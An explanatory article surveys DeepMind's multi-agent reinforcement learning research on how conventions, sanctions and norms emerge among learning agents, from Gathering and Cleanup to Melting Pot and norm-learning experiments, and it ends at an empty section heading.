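# How shared norms emerge among learning agents: DeepMind's multi-agent research

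## What is a norm among learning agents, and when does a norm conflict correct itself?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or learning agent, adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward, a number it receives for certain events, such as picking up food. Since 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the London laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) have used such agents to study how a population without a ruler comes to cooperate and enforce common rules. The group worked on norms with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist then at Berkeley.

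*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without coordinating first. Each system may have a different standard for a fair deal. Unless learning agents tend to resolve such differences by themselves, someone has to design a way to handle them in advance.

### How the experiments work

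Theorists of cooperation had long relied on games whose payoffs fit in a small table. In the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperating partner gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In larger groups the selfish act is often free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to produce it, as when a driver uses a village road but leaves the repairs to the neighbours.

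Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperation in life is usually a long course of behaviour rather than a single choice. An agent has to learn how to cooperate while it is still learning whether cooperation is worthwhile. They therefore built social dilemmas that unfold over time in a grid world, a flat map of squares on which agents move, turn and fire a beam. Each agent sees only a small window of coloured pixels around itself. It is not told what the pixels mean, what the other agent's goal is or what the rules are.

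Each agent has its own neural network, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring in a given situation. Call that estimate Q(o, a), where o is what the agent sees and a is the action. After every step the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

The term r is the reward just received, and max Q(o′, a′) is the most future reward the agent now expects from its next view, o′. The discount γ, 0.99 by default, makes later rewards count slightly less. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, and α sets how much of that gap the agent closes with each update. The agents act at random early in training and later mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They all learn at once, and none reasons about the others' learning, so each agent experiences the others as a changing part of its environment.

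In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can remove its rival from the map for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. Hitting the rival earns no points, but removing it leaves the apples to the shooter. After 40 million training steps, agents had become aggressive where apples were scarce or where hits removed the rival for a long time, and they fired less where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both are close by. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger.

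To check that the two games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues matched agents from peaceful training conditions against agents from hostile ones and put the average rewards in a two-by-two table. Both games could yield a Prisoner's Dilemma. But larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, because the harder skill to learn is aiming at a moving rival in the first game and hunting together in the second. The payoff table doesn't capture this difference in difficulty. The result suggests that a group may stay in a bad pattern because a better one is hard to learn, even where the better one would bring higher rewards.

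Agents of this kind, with two layers of 32 artificial neurons, are now outdated, but the experiments with them matter for the mechanisms they isolate. Researchers still use grid worlds as test suites, such as *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Leibo's group, however, has moved to agents built on language models, which can talk to one another. Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins, has done the same. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, tests whether a language model can pick up a community's unstated rule.

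### From equilibrium to norm

The usual example of a convention is the side of the road on which people drive. If everyone keeps left, a driver who moves to the right gains nothing and risks a crash. Everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, a pattern in which no agent gains by changing its behavior alone. Everyone keeping right is another. Leibo (2025) points out in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at MIT, that game theory cannot be used to predict which of the two a population will end up in.

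A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others have followed it before, where another pattern could have served. For example, drivers keep left in Britain and right in North America because people there already did. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. It requires that if the precedent had been different, the behaviour would have been different in the same way. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium but not a convention, because a player defects for the higher payoff, whatever anyone did before.

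Drivers also honk at people who drive on the wrong side of the road, and the police fine them. These are sanctions, acts that show approval or disapproval of someone's behaviour. Under the 2024 theory, even gossip that the offender never hears is a sanction. In most of the grid-world experiments, sanctions are cruder. One agent fires a beam that takes reward from another, and the agent that fires often loses some reward too.

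A norm is a standard of behaviour that a whole group, including strangers, upholds through a shared pattern of sanctions. Driving on the left in Britain is both a convention and a norm. Measuring in centimetres is a convention that needs no sanctions, since the only consequence of inventing a private unit is being unable to compare measurements with other people. A family's rule about washing hands on coming home is enforced by sanctions, but it applies only to people who know one another, so it is not a norm in this sense.

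The difference matters because sanctions, unlike conventions, can get people to do something they would rather not do, by changing which choice is better for them. A village that fines drivers who skip road repairs has turned a social dilemma into a situation where doing the work is the better choice. Sanctions can enforce a norm whatever its content, and Leibo and colleagues note that shared standards of appropriate behaviour can also stabilise bad behaviour.

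The collaboration with Hadfield made this idea usable for simple agents. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) treats normativity as the practice of classifying actions as sanctionable or permitted and punishing the sanctionable ones. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea in a grid world. The agents there need no concept of a rule. An agent complies if it avoids what the others punish, and it learns to do so only once the others have learned to punish reliably. However, the environment determines which actions are sanctionable, using a rule the researchers wrote. The agents learn to enforce that rule, but the experiment does not show whether they could have arrived at it themselves or replaced it.

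Some researchers use the word "norm" more loosely. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes a strand of research in which a norm counts as having "emerged" once enough agents behave alike, with no sanctions in the model. By the definitions above, such shared behavior is at most a convention.

### Why agents that want to agree may fail to

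Suppose two drivers share a road and their cars may suit different sides. The payoffs below come from Stastny and colleagues, whose game has players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. In each cell, the first number is the first driver's payoff and the second is the other driver's.

| | Both keep left | Both keep right | They pick different sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cars | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
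| Cars built for different sides | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Unequal stakes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In every row both drivers want to agree, and either agreement is an equilibrium. If their cars are identical, they do not care which agreement they reach. If their cars are built for different sides, each prefers a different agreement, but a coin toss that both can see gives each an average of 2.5 and is the fair choice by any impartial standard.

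That common ground disappears when the stakes are unequal, because respectable principles then lead to different choices. An agent built to maximise the total payoff chooses left, for a total of 5 against 4. An agent built to protect whoever is worse off chooses right, where the lower payoff is 2 instead of 1. An agent built to maximise the product of the two payoffs chooses the coin toss, which yields averages of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, against 4 for either left or right.

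Stastny and colleagues call the resulting clash normative disagreement, and it can happen even when neither agent is selfish. Suppose the first driver's agent tries to protect whoever is worse off, while the second driver's agent tries to maximise the total. The first agent steers for the outcome that pays each of them 2, even though the other outcome would pay it 4. The second agent steers for that other outcome, even though it would get only 1. Both agents are being generous, but because they aim for different outcomes, both get 0.

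Even full information does not remove the difficulty. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that an outcome one agent considers fair can look like exploitation to another, even when both can see all the payoffs. An agent that always gave way would end the conflict, but others could then take advantage of it. Repeating the game may not help either. A coherent norm for the repeated game is "keep left, and respond to any departure by continuing to keep left". If one agent followed this norm and another followed the same norm for keeping right, each would treat the other as the offender and punish it by continuing the standoff.

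Continued learning could break the deadlock, since an agent that keeps earning 0 would gain by switching. But each would gain more if the other switched first. If the companies finish training before their systems meet, as in the case Stastny and colleagues have in mind, the systems won't learn any further unless someone has arranged for it.

### What would count as self-correction

A norm conflict is a case in which agents favour or follow different conventions or norms in the same situation. It differs from the conflict over whether to cooperate at all, which Gathering and Wolfpack model. In Gathering, agents are tempted to shoot each other even though what counts as peaceful behaviour is clear. Stastny and colleagues exclude simple social dilemmas of this sort from normative disagreement because they have one obvious cooperative outcome. Agents that learn to stop shooting have overcome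 a temptation, but this is little evidence of whether they could settle a difference of principle.

Agents that learn together from scratch may instead disagree over which convention to adopt. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) study this case, which they call "conflictual coordination", in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. Every agent does better with any convention than with none, but subgroups prefer different ones. These agents have no habits to unlearn. If one convention gains a lead by chance, the lead can grow, because each agent that adopts the convention gives the others more reason to adopt it too.

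A different problem arises when groups with settled norms meet and disagree over whose norm should prevail. If British and American drivers moved to an island that had no cars before, both groups would arrive with habits that had always worked and would be ready to honk at anyone on the wrong side. The sanctions that kept order within each group would then worsen the conflict between them. This case is the closest to that of separately trained AI systems, and in 2021 Stastny and colleagues found much less work on it in the literature on norms.

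"Self-correction" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the agents' own learning brings them to one shared norm without outside help, or that it moves the group off a bad norm. The first may make the second harder. Leibo's talk includes a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose A and 3 each if both choose C. A pair at A would do better at C, but a player who switches alone loses, so neither has a reason to switch when agents learn by trial and error one at a time. If there are also sanctions for breaking the norm, the first to switch is also punished.

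Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that, outside the simulations, some norms become entrenched even though they do harm. They also cite an experiment with people in which a minority of around 25 per cent tipped a whole group to its own convention. Such tipping ends a disagreement, but the minority's convention need not be the better one.

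Whether a norm is bad can depend on the standard used to judge it. A is clearly bad, since everyone would gain by leaving it. But with the unequal stakes in the table, the group should drive on the left by one standard and on the right by the other. An experimenter who reports that agents moved to a "better" norm in such a case has chosen one standard over the other.

Leibo and his co-authors mostly don't ask whether norm conflicts correct themselves. The 2017 paper aims to describe "what social effects emerge" when agents follow a given learning rule, and the later work examines how conventions and enforcement arise and what keeps them stable. Reading the results as evidence on self-correction is therefore an inference that needs testing against each experiment. Agreement in behaviour is weak evidence of self-correction because, as *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out, different social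 processes can produce similar end states. Stronger evidence would come from agents that start out in conflict, or with a norm that harms all of them, and resolve the conflict or abandon the norm without the researchers changing the rewards or rules.

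## Does a dislike of unequal rewards make agents cooperate, and does cooperation last with new partners?

The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack learned only from their own rewards. People often also care how their share compares with other people's. Economists call this inequity aversion and use it to explain why players in laboratory games give money away or pay to punish a free rider. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built this preference into learning agents and tested whether groups of five would then cooperate.

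### Cleanup and Harvest

In both games an apple is worth 1 point, and selfish behaviour earns rewards immediately but does damage later. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a body of water that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each round starts with the waste just above that level, so there are no apples to eat until an agent leaves the field to clean the water. An agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five stay, none of them gets any apples.

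In Harvest, cooperating means leaving some apples unpicked rather than cleaning. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby. On each step, the chance of regrowth is 5 per cent with three or more apples within two squares, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and zero with none. An agent that picks every apple in a patch briefly gets a lot of food, but nothing grows back there for the rest of the round.

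Agents in either game can also fire a beam that fines another agent. If the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 point and the target loses 50. A miss has no penalty.

Hughes and colleagues checked that Cleanup and Harvest were social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. They compared what a cooperator and a defector earned for each possible number of other cooperators. In both games a group of cooperators did better than a group of defectors, but an individual could gain by defecting.

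### How inequality enters the reward

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion in 1999. In a group of N players, player i with payoff rᵢ has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, and the β term is a penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues call them, loosely, envy and guilt.

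The formula assumes that everyone is paid at the same moment. In a grid world one agent may eat an apple now and another ten steps later, so a comparison at any single step would find inequality where there is none. Each agent therefore gets a running total, e, that fades over time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

The product γλ, which is below 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade from the running totals. The agent learns from its own latest reward minus the two penalties, which are calculated from these totals instead of the payoffs.

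Suppose one agent has a total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. Each poorer agent is 8 behind the richer one, so with α = 5 it loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 points on that step, the value of ten apples. The richer agent is 8 ahead of each of the other four, so with β = 0.05 it loses 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4 points. These values of α and β gave the strongest results in the experiments.

The example also shows why an envious agent would give up reward to punish. If one of the poorer agents fines the richer one, the richer agent's total falls to −40 and the punisher's falls from 2 to 1. The punisher now trails only the three other agents, by 1 each, and loses 3.75 to envy. Including the 1 point it gave up to impose the fine, it loses 4.75 on that step instead of 10. The punisher is better off immediately, even if the fine never changes the richer agent's behaviour.

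In small two-player tests, the penalties had the effects the economic theory predicts. Agents without the penalties never pressed a button that sent their own apples to a neighbour, but guilty agents sometimes did. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, even though they gained no apples from doing so.

### Why guilt works in one game and envy in the other

Agents with neither penalty failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better. Two of the five cleaned steadily, and the group collected a large reward. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. But a single envious agent among five could keep the apples growing by fining those who took too many.

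In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce its penalty, because cleaning makes apples for the others to eat. A fine is less useful because it makes free riding less rewarding without making cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, the guilt signal is noisy because it depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly, so it teaches an agent little about when to hold back. A fine that arrives just as an agent is overharvesting does teach it when to hold back.

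In both games, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity signal. Learning agents have trouble connecting an apple eaten now with an empty field much later, and the penalty works as an early warning. Inequity aversion therefore helps partly by making learning easier, which fits the earlier finding from Gathering and Wolfpack that a group may miss a good outcome because it is hard to learn.

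Envy kept the apples in Harvest from running out, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Guilt avoids this waste, but it works only if enough agents already cooperate. Suppose a defector earns d in the short run and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If a share s of a large group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the average by s(d − c). A guilty defector subtracts that lead, multiplied by some weight g, and is left with d − g·s·(d − c). This is less than c only when g × s is greater than 1. With g = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating before guilt makes defection the worse choice. Early in Cleanup, several agents happen to clean, so guilt can discourage defection. In Harvest, agents first learn to overharvest, so there are too few cooperators for guilt to work.

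Hughes and colleagues accept that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and must make up most of the group. The experimenter also has to choose the mix of agent types, and a mix that works in one game may fail in another.

The experiment has a larger limitation as evidence about norm conflicts, because the researchers built the same standard of fairness, equal rewards, into every agent that had one. The agents could also see everyone's running total at every step, so they could not disagree about who was ahead. One envious agent fining others also isn't a norm in the sense used here, because the rest of the group doesn't share in the enforcement. The results show that a built-in preference can solve a social dilemma, but not how agents with different ideas of fairness would come to share one.

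### Melting Pot: cooperation among strangers

Hughes and colleagues also tested their agents with the same partners they had trained with. Agents that learn together can adapt so closely to one another that they fail with anyone else. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) created a set of tests for this problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They compare the problem to one faced by a self-driving car company, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

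A population of agents first trains in a game for a billion steps. The researchers then place some of its members in the same game with agents they have never met, and average only the tested agents' rewards. In "visitor" tests, the strangers outnumber the tested agents, who may have to work out the local conventions by watching. "Resident" tests put the strangers in the minority and check whether the residents keep cooperating when they are present. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

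The first version had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tried three learning methods: A3C, which Hughes and colleagues had used; V-MPO, a newer method with a strong record in single-player games; and OPRE, a method designed for groups. They also tried "prosocial" versions, in which all players shared their rewards during training. Scores usually ran from 0, for an agent that moved at random, to 1, for an agent that had trained on the test itself. V-MPO scored highest on average, but the three methods did about equally well in games that mix cooperation and competition.

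Agents that did well in training sometimes did badly when their partners changed. In a version of the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in training as selfish ones, but scored closer to random with strangers. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In a game about running chemical reactions, OPRE agents did well in training and with strangers, but badly with copies of themselves. Some had learned jobs that were useful only if others did different ones. The guilty agents in Cleanup might have had the same problem, because their group had two steady cleaners.

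Yet in Clean Up, Melting Pot's seven-player version of the river game, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Sharing rewards helped agents resist the temptation to free ride, but it also left them open to exploitation. Leibo and colleagues concluded that agents would have to balance selfishness and generosity depending on who they were playing with. They did not test inequity-averse agents, which would have faced a further obstacle because Melting Pot does not show agents one another's rewards during tests.

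*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. In the Clean Up scenarios, good behaviour depends heavily on who else is playing. Visitors to a population that always cleans should just eat, since more cleaning would be wasted. Four residents joined by three free riders have to do all the cleaning themselves, preferably at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them. In another scenario, visitors meet agents that eat for 200 steps before they start to clean, and punishing them too soon may spoil a good arrangement.

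The ranking of methods changed in the second version. An updated A3C came first and OPRE last. The researchers suspect this was mainly because A3C had gained a component that rescales rewards, so a method's rank may reflect engineering more than social skill. In several groups of games, including cooking and capture the flag, all the methods scored close to random. In one cooking scenario, a random agent beat every trained one because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers. The scoring scale could also mislead. In a game called Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the others looked good by comparison, although none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate.

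Raw rewards can vary widely between training and test scenarios. *marl-jax* (2023), which presents software for experiments of this kind, reports that agents trained with a standard method, IMPALA, on Melting Pot's game Daycare earned about 66 points in training, then 0.9, 109 and 0.2 in three test scenarios. Some of that spread may arise because the scenarios don't necessarily offer equal opportunities to earn rewards, but the training score didn't predict any of the test scores well.

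### The 2023 contest and later results

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an open contest in 2023 that invited other researchers to improve on earlier methods and drew more than 600 participants. It used four games: Clean Up, a Prisoner's Dilemma for eight players, a struggle over territory, and a berry-planting game in which groups prefer different crops. In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 unseen scenarios, and 8 teams beat the best earlier method.

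The winning team had written its agents' rules by hand. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents opened the territory game by turning and firing in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger, and hunted strangers down. In Clean Up they lined up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the water went to clean. Those two could go back to eating once they saw two or three other players in the water, which left the cleaning to any strangers that would do it.

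The fixed sequence is a convention that works rather like a secret handshake. It makes cooperation easier among agents that know it and makes everyone else a target. The contest rewarded this because it counted only the tested agents' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the strangers badly off. In one recording, two agents kill the only stranger on the map and then share the territory peacefully.

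Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to see which social skills the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made, such as returning favours or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues estimated each entry's chance of success when a given demand was present, and a base chance when it was absent. Top entries stood out mainly for their high base chance, meaning they did best where cooperation wasn't needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions than some of the leaders. The estimates for individual skills are rough because few scenarios tested some of them. Sanctioning and teaching always appeared in the same scenarios, so the data can't separate the two.

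Trivedi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem". More recent work has made progress on parts of it. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests a method that tries to predict what a partner is about to do. In a two-player version of Melting Pot's mining game, with three partners that the agents had not trained with, the method did better than those it was compared with. This test covered pairs in a cooperative game, not the larger groups and sharper conflicts of Clean Up. The contest's organisers have moved on to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that keeps the premise that a cooperative agent should be able to cooperate with partners it doesn't know.

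Agents in Melting Pot stop learning before they meet unfamiliar partners, so their scores reflect how trained agents behave when they first meet. The tests can't show whether the agents would adjust to one another if they kept learning, and they don't pair agents trained on different standards of fairness. Poor scores are therefore not direct evidence that norm conflicts persist.

### Bias towards one's own group

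Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, did let two groups keep learning together. They trained eight red and eight blue agents in a game where agents collect coloured resources and then choose a partner to interact with. Both partners earn more if they have collected a lot of the same resources. An agent's own colour has no effect on rewards, and the agents had no built-in preference for either group.

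Each agent spent part of its time only with agents of its own colour and part in a group of eight. The researchers varied the group's mix from all one colour to four of each. At intervals they copied an agent, switched off the copy's learning and let it choose between a red and a blue partner, neither of which could move.

Agents of both colours came to prefer their own colour. Familiarity was enough to produce this bias, because an agent had more chances to learn that approaching its own colour earned a reward. The bias was at its maximum when the groups never met. Any contact between them reduced it over time, and more contact reduced it further, though it faded much more slowly than it formed. The bias was also smaller when the researchers made the two colours look more alike.

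The bias stayed very strong when a wall separated the colours, even though the two groups could see each other. It vanished when the researchers instead divided the map into eight cells, seven of which could hold only one agent of each colour, so that most possible partners came from the other group.

A further experiment made one agent in each group a worse partner by freezing both agents for longer when they interacted. A single pixel of a different colour identified each individual. Agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups when the delay was very long, and in neither when it was short. At intermediate delays, they were better at singling out the bad partner in their own group than in the other. Runs with a larger gap also tended to show more bias overall, with correlations of about 0.6 across 13 runs. Köster and colleagues suggest that agents with little experience of the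 other group generalised from one bad member to the whole group.

This is a kind of self-correction, since the agents' learning removed the bias without any change in the rewards. But the conditions were close to ideal, because partners from both groups were equally rewarding and no agent could avoid the other group permanently. The agents also had no norms to give up, since neither group had a rule that the other broke and no agent punished another for mixing.

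Even so, an individual could not avoid the pattern alone. Köster and colleagues trained one agent with equal experience of both colours and then put it among biased agents. It still interacted more with its own colour, because an interaction also depends on what the other agents do.

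## Can agents that learn together settle on one rule and enforce it?

The red and blue agents that came to favour their own colour had no norm to enforce. A group has a norm only if its members agree on what to punish and learn to punish it reliably. DeepMind researchers first studied enforcement alone, by writing the rule themselves.

### Enforcing a rule the agents did not choose

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put eight agents at a time in a world with 24 kinds of berry. A berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats become worth only 1 point each, so it loses 36 points over the next twelve. But the agent can't see that it is poisoned, and by the time the loss begins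 it has eaten many other berries.

Some groups had a rule against eating the pink berry. An agent that broke the rule was marked with a different colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could give up 20 points to fire a beam that took 35 from its target. If the target was marked, the agent that fired also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and citizens enforced it.

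Only groups with the rule learned to avoid the poison. They also earned more in total than groups without it, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The fine gave agents an early signal of harm, as the inequity penalties did in Cleanup and Harvest.

The agents learned the necessary skills in a fixed order. Firing at unmarked neighbours only lost them points, and they stopped doing that first. Then they got better at hitting marked ones. They began to leave the pink berries alone only once punishment had become effective.

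A third set of groups had the same rule plus a pointless one against eating a harmless berry. Although each punishment of a marked agent lowers the group's total score by 20 points, these groups earned more in the middle of training than groups with only the useful rule. Forbidding two berries produced more offenders early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so this practice also helped them enforce the rule against the poisonous berry. Later in training, agents with two rules ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

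To test this explanation, Köster and colleagues copied agents at different stages of training, switched off the copies' learning and put each in a room with a single object. Agents trained under both rules punished a marked agent sooner and were more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. The researchers also compared 15 populations under each set of rules. With the useful rule alone, populations that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. With both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance.

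In the published paper, the groups with the pointless rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal periods of training, and the first two of these results remain significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. In the 2020 preprint, which has the same payoffs, Köster and colleagues report the benefit in the third to fifth periods. The two versions probably just number the periods differently, since the test statistics are identical and the preprint labels the last of the three periods both fifth and sixth.

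A second, more important difference is that some populations in the preprint with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while none that also had the pointless rule did. The researchers took this as a sign that the pointless rule made enforcement steadier. This result is weaker evidence than the gain in earnings because the published paper leaves it out. The preprint also includes tests with more kinds of berry and longer delays before the poison acts. The pointless rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, though the pattern was uneven.

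The gain in earnings was temporary. In an intermediate version, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the gain may have faded because of the cost of maintaining a useless norm. They call such costs "a strong counterweight" to the value of pointless rules in the real world.

These agents could not correct a bad rule, because the environment marked the offenders. An agent earned the same points for punishing someone who ate a harmless but forbidden berry as for punishing someone who ate a poisonous one, and it gave up 15 points if it ignored the harmless offence. In the preprint, Köster and colleagues leave how norms emerge, and how they can change, to later work.

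### Choosing a crop when tastes differ

In their other 2020 experiment, on conventions among agents with different preferences, Köster and colleagues let the agents choose how to behave. The game, Allelopathic Harvest, has 24 agents and 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can recolour an unripe plant, and the more plants share a colour, the faster plants of that colour ripen. Everyone therefore does best in a field of one colour, but the agents have different favourites.

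Köster and colleagues measure a convention by how far the mix of plant colours departs from what the agents' tastes alone would produce. If 11 of the 24 agents prefer red, and all agents plant only their favourite colour, about 46 per cent of the plants should be red. A larger share means that some agents are planting red even though they prefer another colour.

The agents never fully settled on one colour when the field began with equal numbers of each. Even when all 24 preferred the same colour, they stopped increasing its share at about 58 per cent of the field, because beyond that point each agent did better by leaving the planting to others. When the agents were split into four equal groups by preferred colour, they made little progress towards any single colour. They also ate less and fired more often at one another with a beam that removes its target for 200 steps.

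Agreement was easier when one group was large, because its members were less likely to plant in vain. The researchers varied the share of agents that preferred yellow. The population reached high consumption in seven runs, and yellow plants were widespread in all seven. But some runs with a large yellow group still failed, so a large group was necessary but not sufficient.

In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group at first planted its own colour. The blue group then began planting red, the favourite of the largest group, and the yellow group later did the same. Total planting fell as agents undid less of one another's work. Runs from other random starting points gave similar results.

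This is better evidence of self-correction than agents learning to share a river or stop shooting, because the blue and yellow groups gave up a habit for a convention that favoured another group, with no change in the rules or rewards. However, they had always shared a field with the red group, and their habits were not norms backed by sanctions. Conventions became firmer when the researchers disabled the beam, so they did not depend on punishment.

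The winning colour was not always the one that most agents preferred. With 16 agents in one group and 8 in the other, the smaller group could shift the field towards its colour if its members got a very high reward for it. Groups whose members all had equally strong preferences were generally more successful than groups with a few especially keen members. Köster and colleagues had expected the keen members to help, because they might plant first and draw in the rest.

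Brightness could also decide the outcome. When four equal groups competed, the agents settled on whichever colour the researchers had made brightest. A victory for the group with the stronger taste may raise the total reward, but brightness has no bearing on what a berry is worth, so agents that agree on this basis end their conflict without weighing anyone's interests.

The agents also adapted slowly. In one version, the researchers trained 12 agents with different tastes and drew 24 players from them for each round, using some more than once, so the majority taste varied between rounds. The agents could have learned to go along with each round's majority, but they didn't. Köster and colleagues attribute this to habit learning, and compare the agents to two rowers who must find a new rhythm by trial and error when the wind changes.

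In the hardest test of self-correction, every plant started yellow. Agents from four groups with different tastes soon learned to leave the field alone and ate as many berries as the game allowed, which was a good result given their differences. But when all the agents preferred red, they still did not establish red or pursue it strongly, although an all-red field would have been worth twice as much to each of them. The field returned to yellow at the start of each round, so they would have had to keep replanting it. Köster and colleagues mention this result only in passing, without a graph, but it shows agents keeping an arrangement that all of them would have gained by replacing, even though they faced no sanctions.

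### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues tried to get agreement and enforcement to develop together. They assumed that every agent could learn from every punishment in the group, as if drivers shared a record of who had honked at whom. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) classes this as a model in which the content of a norm emerges from learning, whereas Köster and colleagues wrote the berry taboos in advance.

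Each agent has a classifier, a second neural network that learns to predict punishment. The training examples are all the moments when one agent had another within range of its beam. If it fired, the example counts as disapproval. If it held its fire, the example counts as approval. From the scene just before the decision, the classifier estimates the probability p that the group would disapprove. The agent then receives an extra reward:

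- +α if it punishes when p is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes when p is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not punish

In the berry game, the penalty for punishing against the group's standard (β = 0.4) was twice the reward for punishing in line with it (α = 0.2). The agents learn for themselves which behaviour to punish, but the researchers built in the incentive to punish as others do.

The researchers also made free riding easy to see. An agent took on the colour of its latest planting and could turn grey after eating. In an early version, agents in a nearly uniform field kept recolouring plants just to avoid turning grey and looking like free riders, so the researchers changed the rule to make agents turn grey less often.

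Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times, with 16 agents, 384 plants and three colours. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. The researchers also did 10 runs of a variant of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Cleaning both equally is no better than cleaning neither, so the agents have to choose one. Here α was 1 and β was 2.

In both games, groups of agents with the classifier earned more on average than groups of otherwise identical agents without it. In the berry game, the leading colour's average share rose above 50 per cent, and in the cleaning game, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. The earnings include the points that agents lost when others punished them, but leave out the extra rewards for punishing.

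The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain did not come from less punishment. Instead, agents changed whom they punished. In the berry game, the classifier made them more likely to punish agents that planted a rival colour or didn't plant at all, which gave those agents a reason to switch to the leading colour. Because these groups enforced the leading colour, they had a norm and not only a convention.

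### How a group settles on a colour nobody prefers

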